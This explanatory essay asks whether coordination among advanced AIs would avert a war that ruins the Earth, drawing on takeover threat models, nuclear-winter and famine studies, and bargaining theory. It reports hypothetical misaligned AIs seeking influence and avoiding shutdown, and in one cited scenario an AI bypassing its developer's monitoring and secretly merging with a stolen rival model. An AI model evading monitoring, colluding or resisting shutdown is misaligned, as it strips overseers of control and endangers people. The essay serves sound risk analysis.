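# Would coordination among advanced AIs prevent a war that ruins the Earth?

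## What is the argument that coordinated AIs would spare the Earth a war?

Most writing about the risks of very powerful AI imagines a contest between humanity and one machine, but a smaller body of work considers several machines. A few such systems with different goals could fight each other for energy, land and computing hardware, and the fighting could ruin the Earth for humans even if the AIs were indifferent to them. An optimistic reply is that war destroys things every side wants, so AIs intelligent enough to see the waste, and able to make agreements that hold, would divide the resources instead of fighting.

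In this argument, an advanced AI is an AI system, or a group of copies working toward one goal, that can plan, build and fight better than any human organisation. The definition includes groups because a company can run a million copies of the same model. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that one to five companies, each running a million copies of one to three top models, would amount to about ten minds deciding almost everything. A war among AIs would be a war among those ten or so minds, with each group of copies counting as one side.

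What such a war threatens is habitability: the state of the air, climate, water and living world that lets humans survive without sealed shelters.

### Misaligned AIs

A misaligned AI has goals that conflict with what its developers or humanity intended. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* counts an AI as misaligned only if it goes egregiously against its developer's intentions and no other human group controls it. The notes define a takeover as such AIs seizing effectively all power, except through deals with humans that the AIs largely honour.

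AI 2027, a fictional forecast that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, describes how this could happen. A company trains a model called Agent-4 mostly to succeed at difficult tasks. A small part of the training aims at honesty, but except on a narrow range of checkable questions, the process cannot distinguish honest answers from those that only look honest. Agent-4 ends up with the goals that scored best in training, which are to keep doing AI research, gain knowledge and influence, and avoid shutdown. It has almost no concern for human preferences, roughly as most people have none for the preferences of insects. The company runs 300,000 copies at about fifty times human thinking speed, and the copies act together.

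Agent-4 doesn't hate anyone. But a second AI, trained by a different company on different tasks, could end up with different goals, which would give the two something to fight over.

### One AI or many

Whether advanced AIs get the chance to coordinate depends on how many there are. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call a future unipolar if a single superintelligent AI shapes it, and multipolar if several do. In a multipolar world, several AIs or AI-backed powers have comparable strength, and none rules the others.

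Their model of how the question gets settled uses three lengths of time. The lag is how far the second AI runs behind the first. The attack time is how long an AI needs to prepare and carry out a strike that permanently disempowers an unprepared rival, and the defence time is how long the rival needs to become safe from one. The first AI wins outright if

attack time < lag + defence time.

Suppose an attack takes thirty days, a defence takes ten, and the second AI is fifteen days behind. The defence is ready on day 25, so both AIs survive. If the lag is a month instead, the second AI is still unprotected when the attack comes. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein work through an example in which the chance of a unipolar outcome is at least 92 percent for someone who expects the lag to last months and both attack and defence to take days. That figure depends on those expectations and isn't a forecast.

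Beren Millidge, by contrast, leans toward the view in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) that no single AI would gain a decisive lead. A self-improving AI can turn a small lead into a decisive one only if its capability doubles in much less time than the gap between it and its rivals. Older theory assumed doublings within seconds or hours. But Millidge notes that training a successor model commonly takes three to six months, and thin evidence suggests that further self-improvement brings diminishing returns. Chips and power stations are also built on human timescales. And an AI that could beat any one rival might still lose to several of them together, so the weaker ones have good reason to form a coalition against the leader.

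Competition in the industry has moved other forecasters in the same direction. AI 2027 had one American company far ahead. In the AI Futures Project's later scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), the leader has two American competitors only a month behind, because several companies were competing for the lead by the start of 2026.

A close race doesn't rule out a decisive attack. Under Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's inequality, an AI with a one-month lead still wins if it can prepare such an attack in a week. The disagreement is therefore largely about how long an attack takes. Millidge thinks that buying up the market or winning political power would take longer than a lead of a few months allows, and that an engineered disease might take weeks to months. Millidge worries most about a cyberattack that deletes or quietly corrupts the rival model. Defenders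 usually have the advantage in cybersecurity, but nobody knows whether they would keep it against a superintelligence.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, are the best-known proponents of the view that advanced AI would probably kill everyone. Soares doubts that AIs would fight long wars over resources, because he thinks one of them could gain a decisive advantage fairly easily. But in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the 2025 online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the two say that whether there would be one AI or many is "a hard call". They also describe several ways a single AI could emerge. A breakthrough could let the first mover dominate. Or several AIs could build a joint successor, a new AI that pursues an agreed compromise between their goals, or could merge their minds to avoid wasteful competition.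 The last two are peace agreements, so a world with only one AI left may be the result of the coordination that optimists predict.

### Why war among AIs ranks so high among the dangers

In 2023, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described the main ways he thought an AI takeover might kill humanity. He estimated about a 50 percent chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths, and he ranked conflict between powerful AI systems as the most likely cause of human extinction after a takeover.

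He argues that war could ruin the Earth mainly through the pressure to grow quickly, rather than through explosions. An AI society at peace gains almost nothing in the long run by growing a few days faster, but when an AI is fighting a peer, those few days can decide who gets the larger share of everything. A side at war may therefore have to build at full speed, whatever that does to the climate, or seize resources that humans need to live.

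Christiano named two other causes. Relatively weak AIs might kill many people during the takeover itself, by carrying out threats or because they had no surer way of making humans harmless. AIs might also have preferences that conflict with human survival: they might want to turn the Earth in particular into a data centre, be very impatient to expand, or simply dislike people. He thought all of these were likelier than the story most common in popular accounts, in which an AI that cares nothing for humans kills them incidentally for their resources. He thought very slight concern for humans would prevent this, since sparing them would take so few resources.

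Soares answered that he did not expect drawn-out fights over resources, and he attributed his disagreement with Christiano to their different beliefs about how easily one AI could win. The ranking therefore depends on whether there would be one dominant AI or many. If the first AI wins in a week, there is little time for the struggle between peers that Christiano ranks first.

The Redwood Research notes divide the deaths differently. They guess that about half of all people would die in expectation after a takeover, with a 25 percent chance of literal extinction. The largest single source is industrial expansion, with a 25 percent chance of killing a large fraction of humanity and a 15 percent chance of killing everyone. Rivalry is a special case of this, in which AIs caught in a massive industrial race and unable to coordinate might each find that sparing humans would take too large a share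 of the winnings. Christiano counts roughly the same mechanism as war. Both sets of numbers are informal judgements, and Redwood's come with a warning that the notes are low-effort and very speculative. The numbers are mainly useful for showing which mechanisms people who have thought about the question take seriously.

### The argument in five premises

The optimistic argument is seldom written out in full. Laid out step by step, it needs five claims:

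1. A war among advanced AIs could destroy the Earth's habitability.
2. The AIs would themselves lose by such a war. It would be a costly conflict, an outcome that every party to it likes less than some other outcome they could have agreed on.
3. The AIs could find a better deal and keep it. This is coordination: reaching and keeping agreements that leave every party better off than acting alone.
4. Without the war, the danger to the Earth is gone or small.
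5. Humans survive under the peace that results.

Premises 1 to 3 imply that a ruinous war is unlikely. Concluding whether people will be alive afterwards also requires premises 4 and 5, and it is easy to mistake the first conclusion for the second.

Millidge offers the fullest recent case for premise 3. *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), the text of a talk given in San Diego in December 2025, suggests that AIs may turn out to be "hyper-cooperators". They could share internal states directly rather than through language, and they could merge. They could remember a betrayal indefinitely, and because they would not die, there would be no final round in which cheating was safe. They could read each other's code and thoughts, which might make deception close to impossible. This openness could also let them make credible commitments, which are promises or threats that others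 can see will be carried out. Humans fight wars that leave everyone poorer partly because they are short-sighted, and wiser minds might stop fighting them.

In the same talk, Millidge says this kind of cooperation requires parties with roughly equal power, repeated dealings, and goals that are not completely opposed. An AI that wants only paperclips and another that wants only staplers have far less to trade than two humans with many changing wants. This also gives some reason to doubt premise 2, since a conflict is costly in the sense above only if both sides would prefer some deal to fighting.

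*Solipsistic superintelligence is unlikely to be cooperative* (2026), a paper on Google DeepMind's website, rejects premise 3. Developers mostly train AI systems to solve tasks alone, in a world that stays fixed while the systems learn. The paper argues that a superintelligence trained this way would probably not be cooperative, however capable it became. If that is right, intelligence alone doesn't produce the skill that the optimists count on.

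Premise 1 is disputed less, though a war that one side won by hacking in an afternoon might leave the forests standing. Premise 4 is doubtful if Redwood Research is right that industrial growth could kill most people without a war. Yudkowsky and Soares dispute premise 5. They accept that AIs might inspect each other's minds and make firm agreements, but they expect those agreements to leave humans out. Humans would then be bystanders, meaning people affected by an agreement or a war but not party to it.

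### Three dangers that are easy to confuse

"AI war ruins the Earth" can refer to at least three different things, and an agreement among AIs affects each of them differently.

One danger is damage from fighting, whether from weapons, sabotage, or a side destroying things to keep them from an enemy. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein warn that humanity could end up a "civilian casualty" of long and fruitless AI warfare, although they tentatively judge a multipolar world safer overall than a unipolar one. If the AIs keep the peace, this danger disappears more or less by definition.

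A race to grow could also damage the Earth, even without fighting. Each AI would build factories and power plants as fast as it could, because a slower one would lose its share, and the waste heat and pollution would pile up. A ceasefire wouldn't prevent this unless the AIs also agreed on how fast to build, which is harder to negotiate and check. Christiano's worry about war is mostly about this kind of damage.

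The remaining danger is that AIs at peace with one another agree to cause damage or ignore it. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, tell a story in which robots gradually become the main producers, consumers and voters. Solar panels on farmland pay better than crops, and pollution that is toxic to humans does not harm machines. Most people starve. Some die in violent protests, but the machines never go to war with one another and nobody sets out to exterminate humanity. Another story in the paper does include a world war, between humans who accept the rule of two AIs and humans who reject it. The survivors live pleasantly for a while, but the AIs then build an economy that doesn't need people and harvest living things, including humans, for material and fuel. The two AIs cooperate throughout, so better coordination between them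 would not have saved anyone.

These stories are invented, so they aren't evidence of how likely any of this is. They do show that premise 4 can be false even if premises 1 to 3 are true.

### Wars for states and wars for the AIs' own goals

The optimistic argument also assumes that the AIs decide whether to fight, which they don't in many scenarios. Critch and Tsimerman describe states that hand their borders to fleets of millions of drones and write "red lines" into the software, partly to appear tough in negotiations. Crossing one line triggers an automatic counterattack, which crosses a deeper line on the other side, and so on. Leaders who want to stop look weak at home. The war spreads until it has killed almost everyone, and the machines keep fighting while the people on their own side die out. In AI 2027, the Pentagon draws up plans to strike Chinese data centres, while diplomats wonder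 whether the United States and China could avoid nuclear war if AI overturned deterrence.

An AI in that position may be perfectly obedient. It may see that the war is a waste and be able to name a settlement that both governments would prefer, but it has no authority to sign one. Whether the governments listen to their AIs matters more here than how well the AIs bargain with each other.

Misalignment can make it easier for rival countries' AIs to coordinate. In the AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario, the United States and China are racing each other when the American Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it. The leading Chinese model, Deep-1, is also misaligned. It bypasses its company's monitoring and talks to the stolen copy, and the two merge into one entity made of hundreds of thousands of instances of both, combined so that neither can betray the other. They coordinate easily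 because neither is loyal to the country that built it. The two governments keep racing, unaware of the deal.

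## How could a war between AIs make the Earth unlivable for humans?

No war among advanced AIs has happened, so the claim that one could make the Earth unlivable rests on studies of what human weapons and industry could do. Advanced AIs might find worse methods, but the existing studies already quantify several kinds of damage and show which parts of the claim are well supported and which are guesswork.

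### Soot and lost harvests

Researchers know most about the damage from nuclear fires. A nuclear explosion over a city ignites buildings and fuel over a wide area, and the fires may merge into a firestorm, whose rising hot air carries soot high into the atmosphere. Rain washes soot out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but soot that reaches the stratosphere, above the weather, can stay for years. Sunlight also heats the dark particles, which warm the air around them and rise with it (self-lofting). The soot blocks some sunlight, so the land cools, rainfall drops, and crops fail even in countries that took no part in the war.

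Famine modelling from 2022 followed this chain from the soot to the dinner table. It ran six amounts of soot through models of climate, crops and fisheries. Three of the six cases show the range:

| Soot in the stratosphere | Weapons used | Killed directly | Without food by the end of year two | Largest fall in crop calories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million tonnes (India and Pakistan) | 100 | 27 million | 255 million | about 7% |
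| 47 million tonnes (India and Pakistan, larger arsenals) | 500 | 164 million | 2.5 billion | up to 50% |
| 150 million tonnes (United States, its allies and Russia) | 4,400 | 360 million | 5.3 billion | about 90% |

The figures are for a modelled world of 6.7 billion people in which international food trade stops, each country feeds as many of its own people as it can, and half of the grain now fed to livestock goes to people instead. If countries shared food evenly, wasted none of it and gave people all the crops now grown for animals, there would be enough for everyone even in the 47-million-tonne case. The 2.5 billion deaths in that case therefore come partly from the cold and partly from the breakdown of trade.

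The atmospheric scientist Brian Toon says in the announcement of a Stanford lecture, CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), that explosions in a nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people, about ten times as many as fallout. He says the loss of harvests and the breakdown of society could kill up to ten times as many as the explosions.

Later crop modelling gives roughly similar results. Shi, Montes and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting agriculture to climate catastrophes*, found that annual maize production could fall by 7 percent after 5 million tonnes of soot and by 80 percent after 150 million, with recovery taking 7 to 12 years. Their model also includes the increase in ultraviolet light, because smoke in the stratosphere destroys ozone. That damage would peak six to eight years after the war and increase the worst-case loss to 87 percent, according to Gizmodo's *Nuclear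 Winter Would Be Even Worse Than We Thought*. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) also projects a significant rise in people's risk of sunburn during the peak years.

### How certain the soot is

In 2021 the US Congress asked for an independent review of the environmental effects of nuclear war. The resulting National Academies report, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), traces the steps from explosion to famine and finds that each one adds uncertainty to the one before. The largest gaps in knowledge are about fires, smoke and how people would behave afterwards. Nobody knows well how much in a modern city would burn, or how much of the smoke would rise high enough to last. The report doesn't estimate a death toll or a change in temperature. The committee ran no models of its own and left out radioactive fallout, which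 was outside its remit.

The committee also thought many older studies assumed too many weapons. Its own largest scenario has 2,000 warheads, less than half the number in the worst famine case.

Climate models give different estimates of how long the same amount of soot would stay in the atmosphere. For 5 million tonnes, the National Academies report lifetimes from about two or three years in one model to about eight in another, where a lifetime is the time it takes for the soot to fall to 37 percent of its starting amount. After five years, about an eighth of the soot would remain if the lifetime were two and a half years, and more than half if it were eight. The dimming also levels off at high loads because soot can't block light that other soot has already blocked, so thirty times as much soot would cause less than thirty times as much dimming.

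Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, reports that university researchers mostly expect nuclear war to cause severe cooling, while those at the US nuclear weapons laboratories mostly doubt it. Ross suspects the laboratories' interests contribute to the disagreement, though he grants that the uncertainties their researchers point to are real. Both groups largely accept that a great deal of soot in the upper atmosphere would cool the planet, but they disagree about whether a war would put that much there.

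For a small war, the two camps' estimates of cooling are closer than their dispute suggests. According to ZME Science, researchers at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory found that smoke from 100 simultaneous firestorms would block sunlight for about four years and cool the surface by 1 to 1.5°C. The University of Exeter's *Nuclear War at Ukraine-Russia border could trigger years of global climate disruption* describes a 2026 simulation in which the Northern Hemisphere cools by about 1°C in the first year, with drops of around 5°C in Russia and 4°C in the United States, and the effects last about six years. The simulation also covers fallout, which the National Academies did not. In it, about 40 percent of the long-lived radioactive material that travels with the soot comes down in the Southern Hemisphere. But the underlying paper, *Nuclear Conflict in Eastern Europe*, assumes that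 five million tonnes of soot reach the stratosphere, which is the disputed step.

Modelling of nuclear war still produces surprising results. *Unexpected land-surface warming following a low-to-moderate forcing hypothetical nuclear war* (2025) used a Canadian climate model and found long-term cooling, but only after a brief warming over land in the first northern summer. Alan Robock, a veteran of the field who reviewed the paper, objected that the model seemed not to lift the soot into the stratosphere and to lose it too quickly. Zhuo, Pausata and colleagues (2026), in *Tropical Small-Scale Nuclear War Fire Emissions Cause Greater Ozone Depletion*, found that a small nuclear war in the tropics could harm the ozone layer more than a large one further north. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027.

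None of these models account for uncertainty about which targets AIs would choose in a war. The Livermore researchers found that fires in suburbs would have little or no effect on the climate, because there is too little to burn in one place. Attacks on isolated data centres and power stations might therefore produce much less soot than attacks on cities with the same number of weapons. But ports, factories and the people who run them are often in cities, and an AI with no concern for humans would have no reason of its own to spare those cities.

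### The Kuwaiti oil fires

Scorched-earth tactics destroy resources or surroundings so that an enemy cannot use them. Iraq used such tactics in 1991 when it burned Kuwait's oil fields. Scientists had predicted beforehand how the fires would affect the climate, and they then measured the actual effects.

Shortly before the Kuwaiti oil fires, Carl Sagan, one of the originators of the nuclear winter theory, warned in the Los Angeles Times (1991) that their smoke could rise on its own and drift across Asia. Zimmer (1992) recounted in *Discover* that Sagan's colleague Richard Turco expected the Middle East to cool by as much as 5 degrees and a thin layer of smoke to spread over the whole Northern Hemisphere. The main worry was that the Asian monsoon would fail. King Hussein of Jordan predicted instead that carbon dioxide from the fires would speed up global warming.

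Hobbs and Radke used two aircraft to measure the smoke from Kuwait's burning oil wells in May and June 1991. Hobbs concluded that it had neither warmed nor cooled the globe, according to *Kuwait Fires Failed To Bring Doomsday* (1992). The smoke stayed fairly low and did not last long in the air. Climate simulations by Bakan and colleagues, in *Climate response to smoke from the burning oil wells in Kuwait* (1991), showed a drop of 4°C around the Gulf, no significant change elsewhere and no weakening of the monsoon.

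The Kuwait fires don't rule out nuclear winter, because a burning oil field is different from a firestorm in a dense city. Smoke from large forest fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019 and 2020 did rise the way Sagan described, reaching the stratosphere, where sunlight lifted it further. But those fires put up at most 20,000 tonnes of soot, 250 times less than the smallest case in the famine modelling. The Kuwait fires do show that an army can deliberately wreck a country's environment without altering the planet's climate. To do global damage, AIs using similar tactics would have to burn far more or attack something with wider effects.

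### Disease, and the loss of power, water and food

Engineered disease would kill people directly, without changing the climate. Michael Vermeer of RAND, an American research organisation, described his team's study of this danger in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand survivors could eventually rebuild the species. But the team thought a combination of diseases could probably kill nearly everyone. The main obstacle would be communities that isolated themselves.

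One rogue AI is enough to release a disease, so the risk depends partly on how many there are. Redwood Research notes that if there are many, it is more likely that at least one would gain from mass deaths, for instance through a pandemic.

A war could also kill many people by breaking the systems that cities depend on. Water pumps and treatment plants need electricity, power stations need fuel and spare parts, and food reaches shops through refrigeration, transport and payment networks. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* argues that even a limited nuclear exchange could bring these systems down far from any explosion, because their designers built them for efficiency and left little slack. Cyberattacks or sabotage could cause the same failures without any fire. There is no good estimate of the deaths. The toll would depend heavily on whether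 a city lost power for three days or a year, and on whether anyone was free to repair the damage. In a continuing war, repair crews and spare parts might also be targets.

A war could make the Earth uninhabitable in the strict sense only by damaging the planet itself. Broken networks can kill billions, but the air and soil would still support farmers.

### War industry

AIs building at full speed, which Christiano worries about, could overheat the Earth if they used enough energy. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts of power, nearly all of which ends up as heat. Spread over the Earth's surface, that is about 0.04 watts per square metre, too little to affect the global climate. An economy using a hundred times as much would release about 4 watts per square metre, roughly the extra heating from doubling the carbon dioxide in the air, which would warm the planet by about 3°C. At a thousand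 times today's energy use, most of the inhabited world would probably be too hot for people to live in without sealed, cooled buildings.

An economy that doubled its energy use every year would use a hundred times as much energy in under seven years. The calculation applies to energy that would not otherwise have reached the ground as heat, such as nuclear power or sunlight collected in space. Solar panels on the ground add much less heat, because the sunlight would have warmed the ground anyway.

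Gases could do the damage with less industry. Vermeer's team judged that ordinary carbon dioxide emissions wouldn't drive humans extinct, since people could move toward the poles. But a few hundred million tonnes of much more powerful greenhouse gases, less than the mass of plastic that humans make in a year, would leave nowhere on Earth cool enough. Toxic waste from mines and factories would add to the harm. (Peacetime growth can have the same effects.)

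### Mass death and extinction

Famine that kills billions of people is a serious possibility after a large nuclear war, but human extinction from nuclear weapons looks unlikely. In the worst famine case, most countries would lose more than three quarters of their people within two years, but Australia could still feed its population because it could still grow wheat. Vermeer's team concluded that some people would probably survive even if all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads were used, because the warheads could not hit everyone or irradiate all the farmland. Even if they burned the most fuel-dense places on Earth, they would produce less ash than the impact that ended the dinosaurs. Toon uses the same comparison to stress the danger, since the impact caused changes similar to those from a nuclear war but more extreme, and about 75 percent of known species died out.

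Vermeer's team considered disease and powerful greenhouse gases plausible causes of extinction, but only if an AI aimed to exterminate humans, controlled the physical systems involved, could recruit human helpers and hide from everyone else, and could keep going after human society had collapsed. In Vermeer's view, none of the scenarios could happen by accident.

The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that an AI already in control would not need to hurry and could deal with the survivors over centuries. This objection is weaker during a war, when no AI has full control and each has a rival to think about, but it applies fully to the winner.

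Vermeer also considers each threat separately, whereas a war could combine them. A disease could much more easily wipe out famine survivors who had lost electricity and medicine. Wartime industry could also overheat the planet even if no AI aimed to exterminate humans.

Some humans could also survive even if the Earth became unlivable. Redwood Research points out that an AI with a slight wish to keep humans alive might boil the oceans and keep some people in a shelter.

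### What the damage costs an AI

Damage from a war matters to an AI only if it destroys something the AI needs or values. Advanced AIs need electricity, computing hardware, chip factories, cooling and machines that can do physical work. They don't eat or breathe, so a war that is catastrophic for humans can do them little harm. The table below applies this reasoning to two AIs that don't care about human welfare. The entries for AIs are inferences from what machines need, since nobody has measured such losses.

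| Kind of damage | Harm to AIs (chip plants, power grids, data centres, robots) | Harm to humans | Would two self-interested AIs have reason to ban it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear attacks on cities and industry | Severe near the explosions; years of weaker solar power if soot spreads | Hundreds of millions killed directly, possibly billions by famine | Yes, while important industry is exposed; less if it is buried or far away |
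| Destruction of chip plants and their suppliers | Severe and slow to repair | Mostly economic at first | Yes, if both depend on the same plants |
| Destruction of power grids | Severe | Severe, through loss of water, heating, medicine and food transport | Yes for shared grids; a grid that only the enemy uses is a tempting target |
| Scorched earth in mines, fuel depots and factories | Severe for the loser, and the winner inherits less | Regional ruin, as in Kuwait | Often, though an AI facing defeat has little left to protect |
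| Engineered disease | None directly; loss of human workers while AIs still need them | Up to nearly everyone | Only while both need people |
| Destruction of crops and farmland | Almost none | Famine | Almost none, except to keep workers fed |
| Toxic air and water | Some corrosion, more filtering | Severe | Weak |
| Waste heat and greenhouse gases | Higher cooling costs, flooded sites | Severe, up to complete loss of habitability | Weak until the heat hampers the machines themselves |

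The rows about industry partly support the optimists. If two AIs both rely on a few chip plants that take years to replace, wrecking those plants hurts the attacker too, and a rule against it would benefit both. Even if the AIs banned nuclear attacks only to protect factories, the ban would also protect human harvests by keeping soot out of the sky.

But dependence favours restraint only when the AIs depend on the same things. An AI at war would want to capture or destroy the data centre that runs its rival. The AIs are most likely to spare things that both sides use now, or that the winner would want to take over intact.

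The lower rows are more worrying for humans. Neither AI loses anything important when crops die or the air becomes toxic, so neither would have a reason to ask for a ban if they negotiated only over their own losses. Crops and air would be safe only if someone in the negotiation cared about humans, or if protecting them happened to require no sacrifice.

### How long AIs would need people

The lack of a defender matters less if nobody has a reason to attack. Disease and crop destruction would be mostly pointless as weapons between AIs that don't rely on humans, though an AI might still threaten to use them against a rival that cares about people. Killing a region's farmers won't slow a rival whose factories are staffed by robots, and it uses up effort that could have gone into attacking the factories. The remaining danger to humans would come from side effects of the fighting, such as soot,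 heat and pollution.

If an AI still relies on people to run its power stations and work its mines, or works for a government that needs soldiers, those people become military targets. If both AIs depend on humans, a disease that crosses borders would also infect the attacker's workers, so both have reason to ban it. A weapon that can be confined to one side's territory doesn't carry that risk, so a ban on it is harder to justify by self-interest alone.

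The worst case is a war in which one AI depends on humans much more than the other does. If one AI relies on robots and the other on ten million human workers, a pandemic would cripple the second and barely affect the first, so the first would give up an advantage by agreeing to a ban on biological weapons. Two AIs of similar intelligence could easily be in this position, because an AI can copy intelligence in minutes but can't build robots that quickly.

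Nobody has a reliable estimate of how long an AI would depend on people. The dependence would end once machines could mine the materials, make the chips, run the power stations and build more machines without human help. For example, if this took a billion robots and an AI started with a million, the number of robots would have to double about ten times. That would take about ten years if the number doubled every year, or two and a half years if it doubled every three months. A missing skill, such as repairing one kind of chip-making machine, could prolong the dependence even after most of the robots exist.

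Fighting destroys robot factories, which keeps people useful to the AIs for longer. But war also gives each AI a strong reason to replace human workers quickly, because its rival can weaken it by attacking the workers it depends on.

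## Why would AIs fight if both sides lose by it?

The optimists' point that war is wasteful holds for states as much as for AIs, yet states keep fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) explains what has to go wrong before intelligent leaders will fight a war they know is wasteful. Fearon's reasoning applies to AIs too, because it assumes only that each side pursues its own goals sensibly.

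An explanation of war has to show why the two sides don't agree on roughly what the war would have decided and skip the war. Two familiar explanations don't do this. One is that no world government stops states from fighting, and the other is that each side expects to gain more from a war than it would lose.

### The bargaining range

Suppose two AIs, A and B, want a prize that they can divide in any proportion, such as the energy output of a region. Call its value 1. If they fight, A wins everything with probability p, and the war costs A an amount a and B an amount b. On average, A can expect p − a from fighting and B can expect 1 − p − b. A peaceful division that gives A the share x and B the rest is better for both whenever

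p − a < x < p + b.

This interval is the bargaining range, the set of peaceful divisions that both sides prefer to fighting. Its width is a + b, the total damage the war would do to the two sides. If A would win with probability 0.6 and war would do 0.1 of damage to each side, A expects 0.5 from war and B expects 0.3. Any share for A between 0.5 and 0.7 leaves both better off than fighting would. Dividing the prize 0.6 to 0.4 gives each side what it would have won on average, without the damage.

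The result gives the optimists good reason to think that AIs would usually lose by fighting, but it assumes that the prize can be divided and that neither side likes gambling with it. Because a and b include only the fighters' own losses, damage that hurts humans but not the AIs would hardly widen the range.

The AIs may fail to reach a deal even when a range of good ones exists. *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) builds on Fearon's work to list four possible causes: private information that a side has reasons to hide, inability to commit, prizes that the sides can neither divide nor draw lots for, and miscoordination.

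### Secrets worth keeping

Private information here means something one side knows about its own strength or willingness to fight but the other doesn't. An AI that is unsure about its rival has to choose between a safe demand and a greedy one.

Suppose the numbers are the same, but A doesn't know what war would cost B. If the cost is 0.1, B will let A have at most 0.7. If it is 0.3, B will let A have up to 0.9. A can demand 0.7, which B will accept either way, or 0.9, which B will accept only if its cost is 0.3. If B refuses, they fight and A gets 0.5. If A thinks there is a 60 percent chance that B's cost is high, demanding 0.9 is worth 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74 on average, which is more than 0.7. So a sensible A makes a demand that has a 40 percent chance of starting a war, even though there was a deal that both would have preferred.

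B can't solve this by announcing that it is ready to fight, because it would say the same thing if it dreaded war. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned Germany that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect, because German leaders expected Russia to make such threats whether or not it meant to fight. A threat becomes convincing when it involves a burden that a bluffer would not accept, such as mobilising an army, but mobilising also brings war closer.

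Sometimes a side hides its strength instead of exaggerating it. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could win, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked immediately. The Japanese had better intelligence and knew how much their army had improved. If the Russians had known this, they might have made concessions. But they had no reason to believe Japan if it simply claimed to be stronger, and Japan would have spoiled its war plan by explaining it. An AI could be in the same position if its strength came from an unpatched flaw in its rival's software, because it couldn't prove the threat without showing the rival what to fix.

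These failures come from the two sides' incentives rather than a lack of ability, so greater intelligence doesn't obviously prevent them. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) argues that general progress in AI may not remove them by default.

Game theorists have a more hopeful argument, called unravelling. If AIs can prove how strong they are, the strongest will do so, because their rivals will then give way without a fight. Those that stay silent then look weaker, so the strongest of them prove their strength too, and this repeats until few secrets are left. Clifton and colleagues accept the argument but point out that it can fail when the proof also reveals a vulnerability or a secret weapon, as it would for the AI with the software flaw.

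### Deals that one side would break

Two AIs with no secrets from each other could still fight. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, notes that private information is a poor explanation for long wars, because after a few years of fighting each side usually knows the other well. This explanation also fits some cases badly, such as 1939, when Britain moved toward war with Germany as it became *more* certain of what Hitler wanted.

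In such cases, the two sides may have no way to enforce a promise. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but who would both rather live in peace than have a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can believe the other's promise to leave him alone.

In the bargaining model, peace breaks down when striking first gives too great an advantage. Suppose A wins with probability 0.75 if it strikes first but only 0.45 if B does, and each side still loses the equivalent of 0.1 of the prize by fighting. A will keep the peace only if it gets at least 0.75 − 0.1 = 0.65 of the prize, and B only if A gets no more than 0.45 + 0.1 = 0.55, so no division satisfies both. Both sides would still prefer many divisions to an open war, but under any of them at least one side would gain by a surprise attack.

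This undercuts one of Millidge's reasons for optimism, that immortal AIs would have no final round in which cheating was safe. A surprise attack that destroys the victim creates a final round, because the victim can't retaliate later. Today's language models often attack in a game with the gunslingers' preferences. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) found that 65 percent of two-player games ended in an attack.

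Fearon doubted that the advantage of striking first had caused many wars by itself. European leaders greatly overrated it in 1914, but they had lived at peace with the same weapons until that July. He thought this advantage more often narrows the range of settlements both sides would prefer to war, which makes the other bargaining problems harder to solve. It could matter more among AIs if a cyberattack could delete an unprepared rival within hours.

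### When one AI is growing faster

The commitment problem most relevant to advanced AIs arises when one side is about to become much stronger than the other. Powell shows that a large, rapid shift in power can lead to war even if both sides foresee the shift and know everything about each other.

Suppose A and B divide a prize worth 1 this year and another worth 1 next year. The winner of a war now would take both prizes. A would win with probability 0.7 now, but B is growing fast, and A's chance will fall to 0.1 by next year. Each side would lose 0.1 from a war in either year, whoever wins.

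If A attacks now, it can expect 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3. To keep the peace, B has to offer A at least that much. B can give up all of this year's prize, which is worth 1. But next year B could get 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 by fighting, so it won't accept less, which leaves at most 0.2 of that year's prize for A. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.2 to A, so A attacks because it expects 1.3 from doing so.

| | A receives | B receives | Total |
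|---|---|---|---|
| War this year | 1.3 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| Peace, B free to renegotiate next year | at most 1.2 | at least 0.8 | 2.0 |
| Peace, B bound to give A 0.35 next year | 1.35 | 0.65 | 2.0 |

The last row shows that both sides would do better than by fighting if B could credibly commit to giving A 0.35 next year. Any binding promise between 0.3 and 0.5 would work. B would gladly make one now, but it can't give up power it doesn't have yet. A knows that B would be strong enough next year to demand 0.8, so peace fails.

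As Fearon stresses, the declining side, A, attacks because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept once B was stronger, not because it fears that B will attack later. B may have no aggressive plans.

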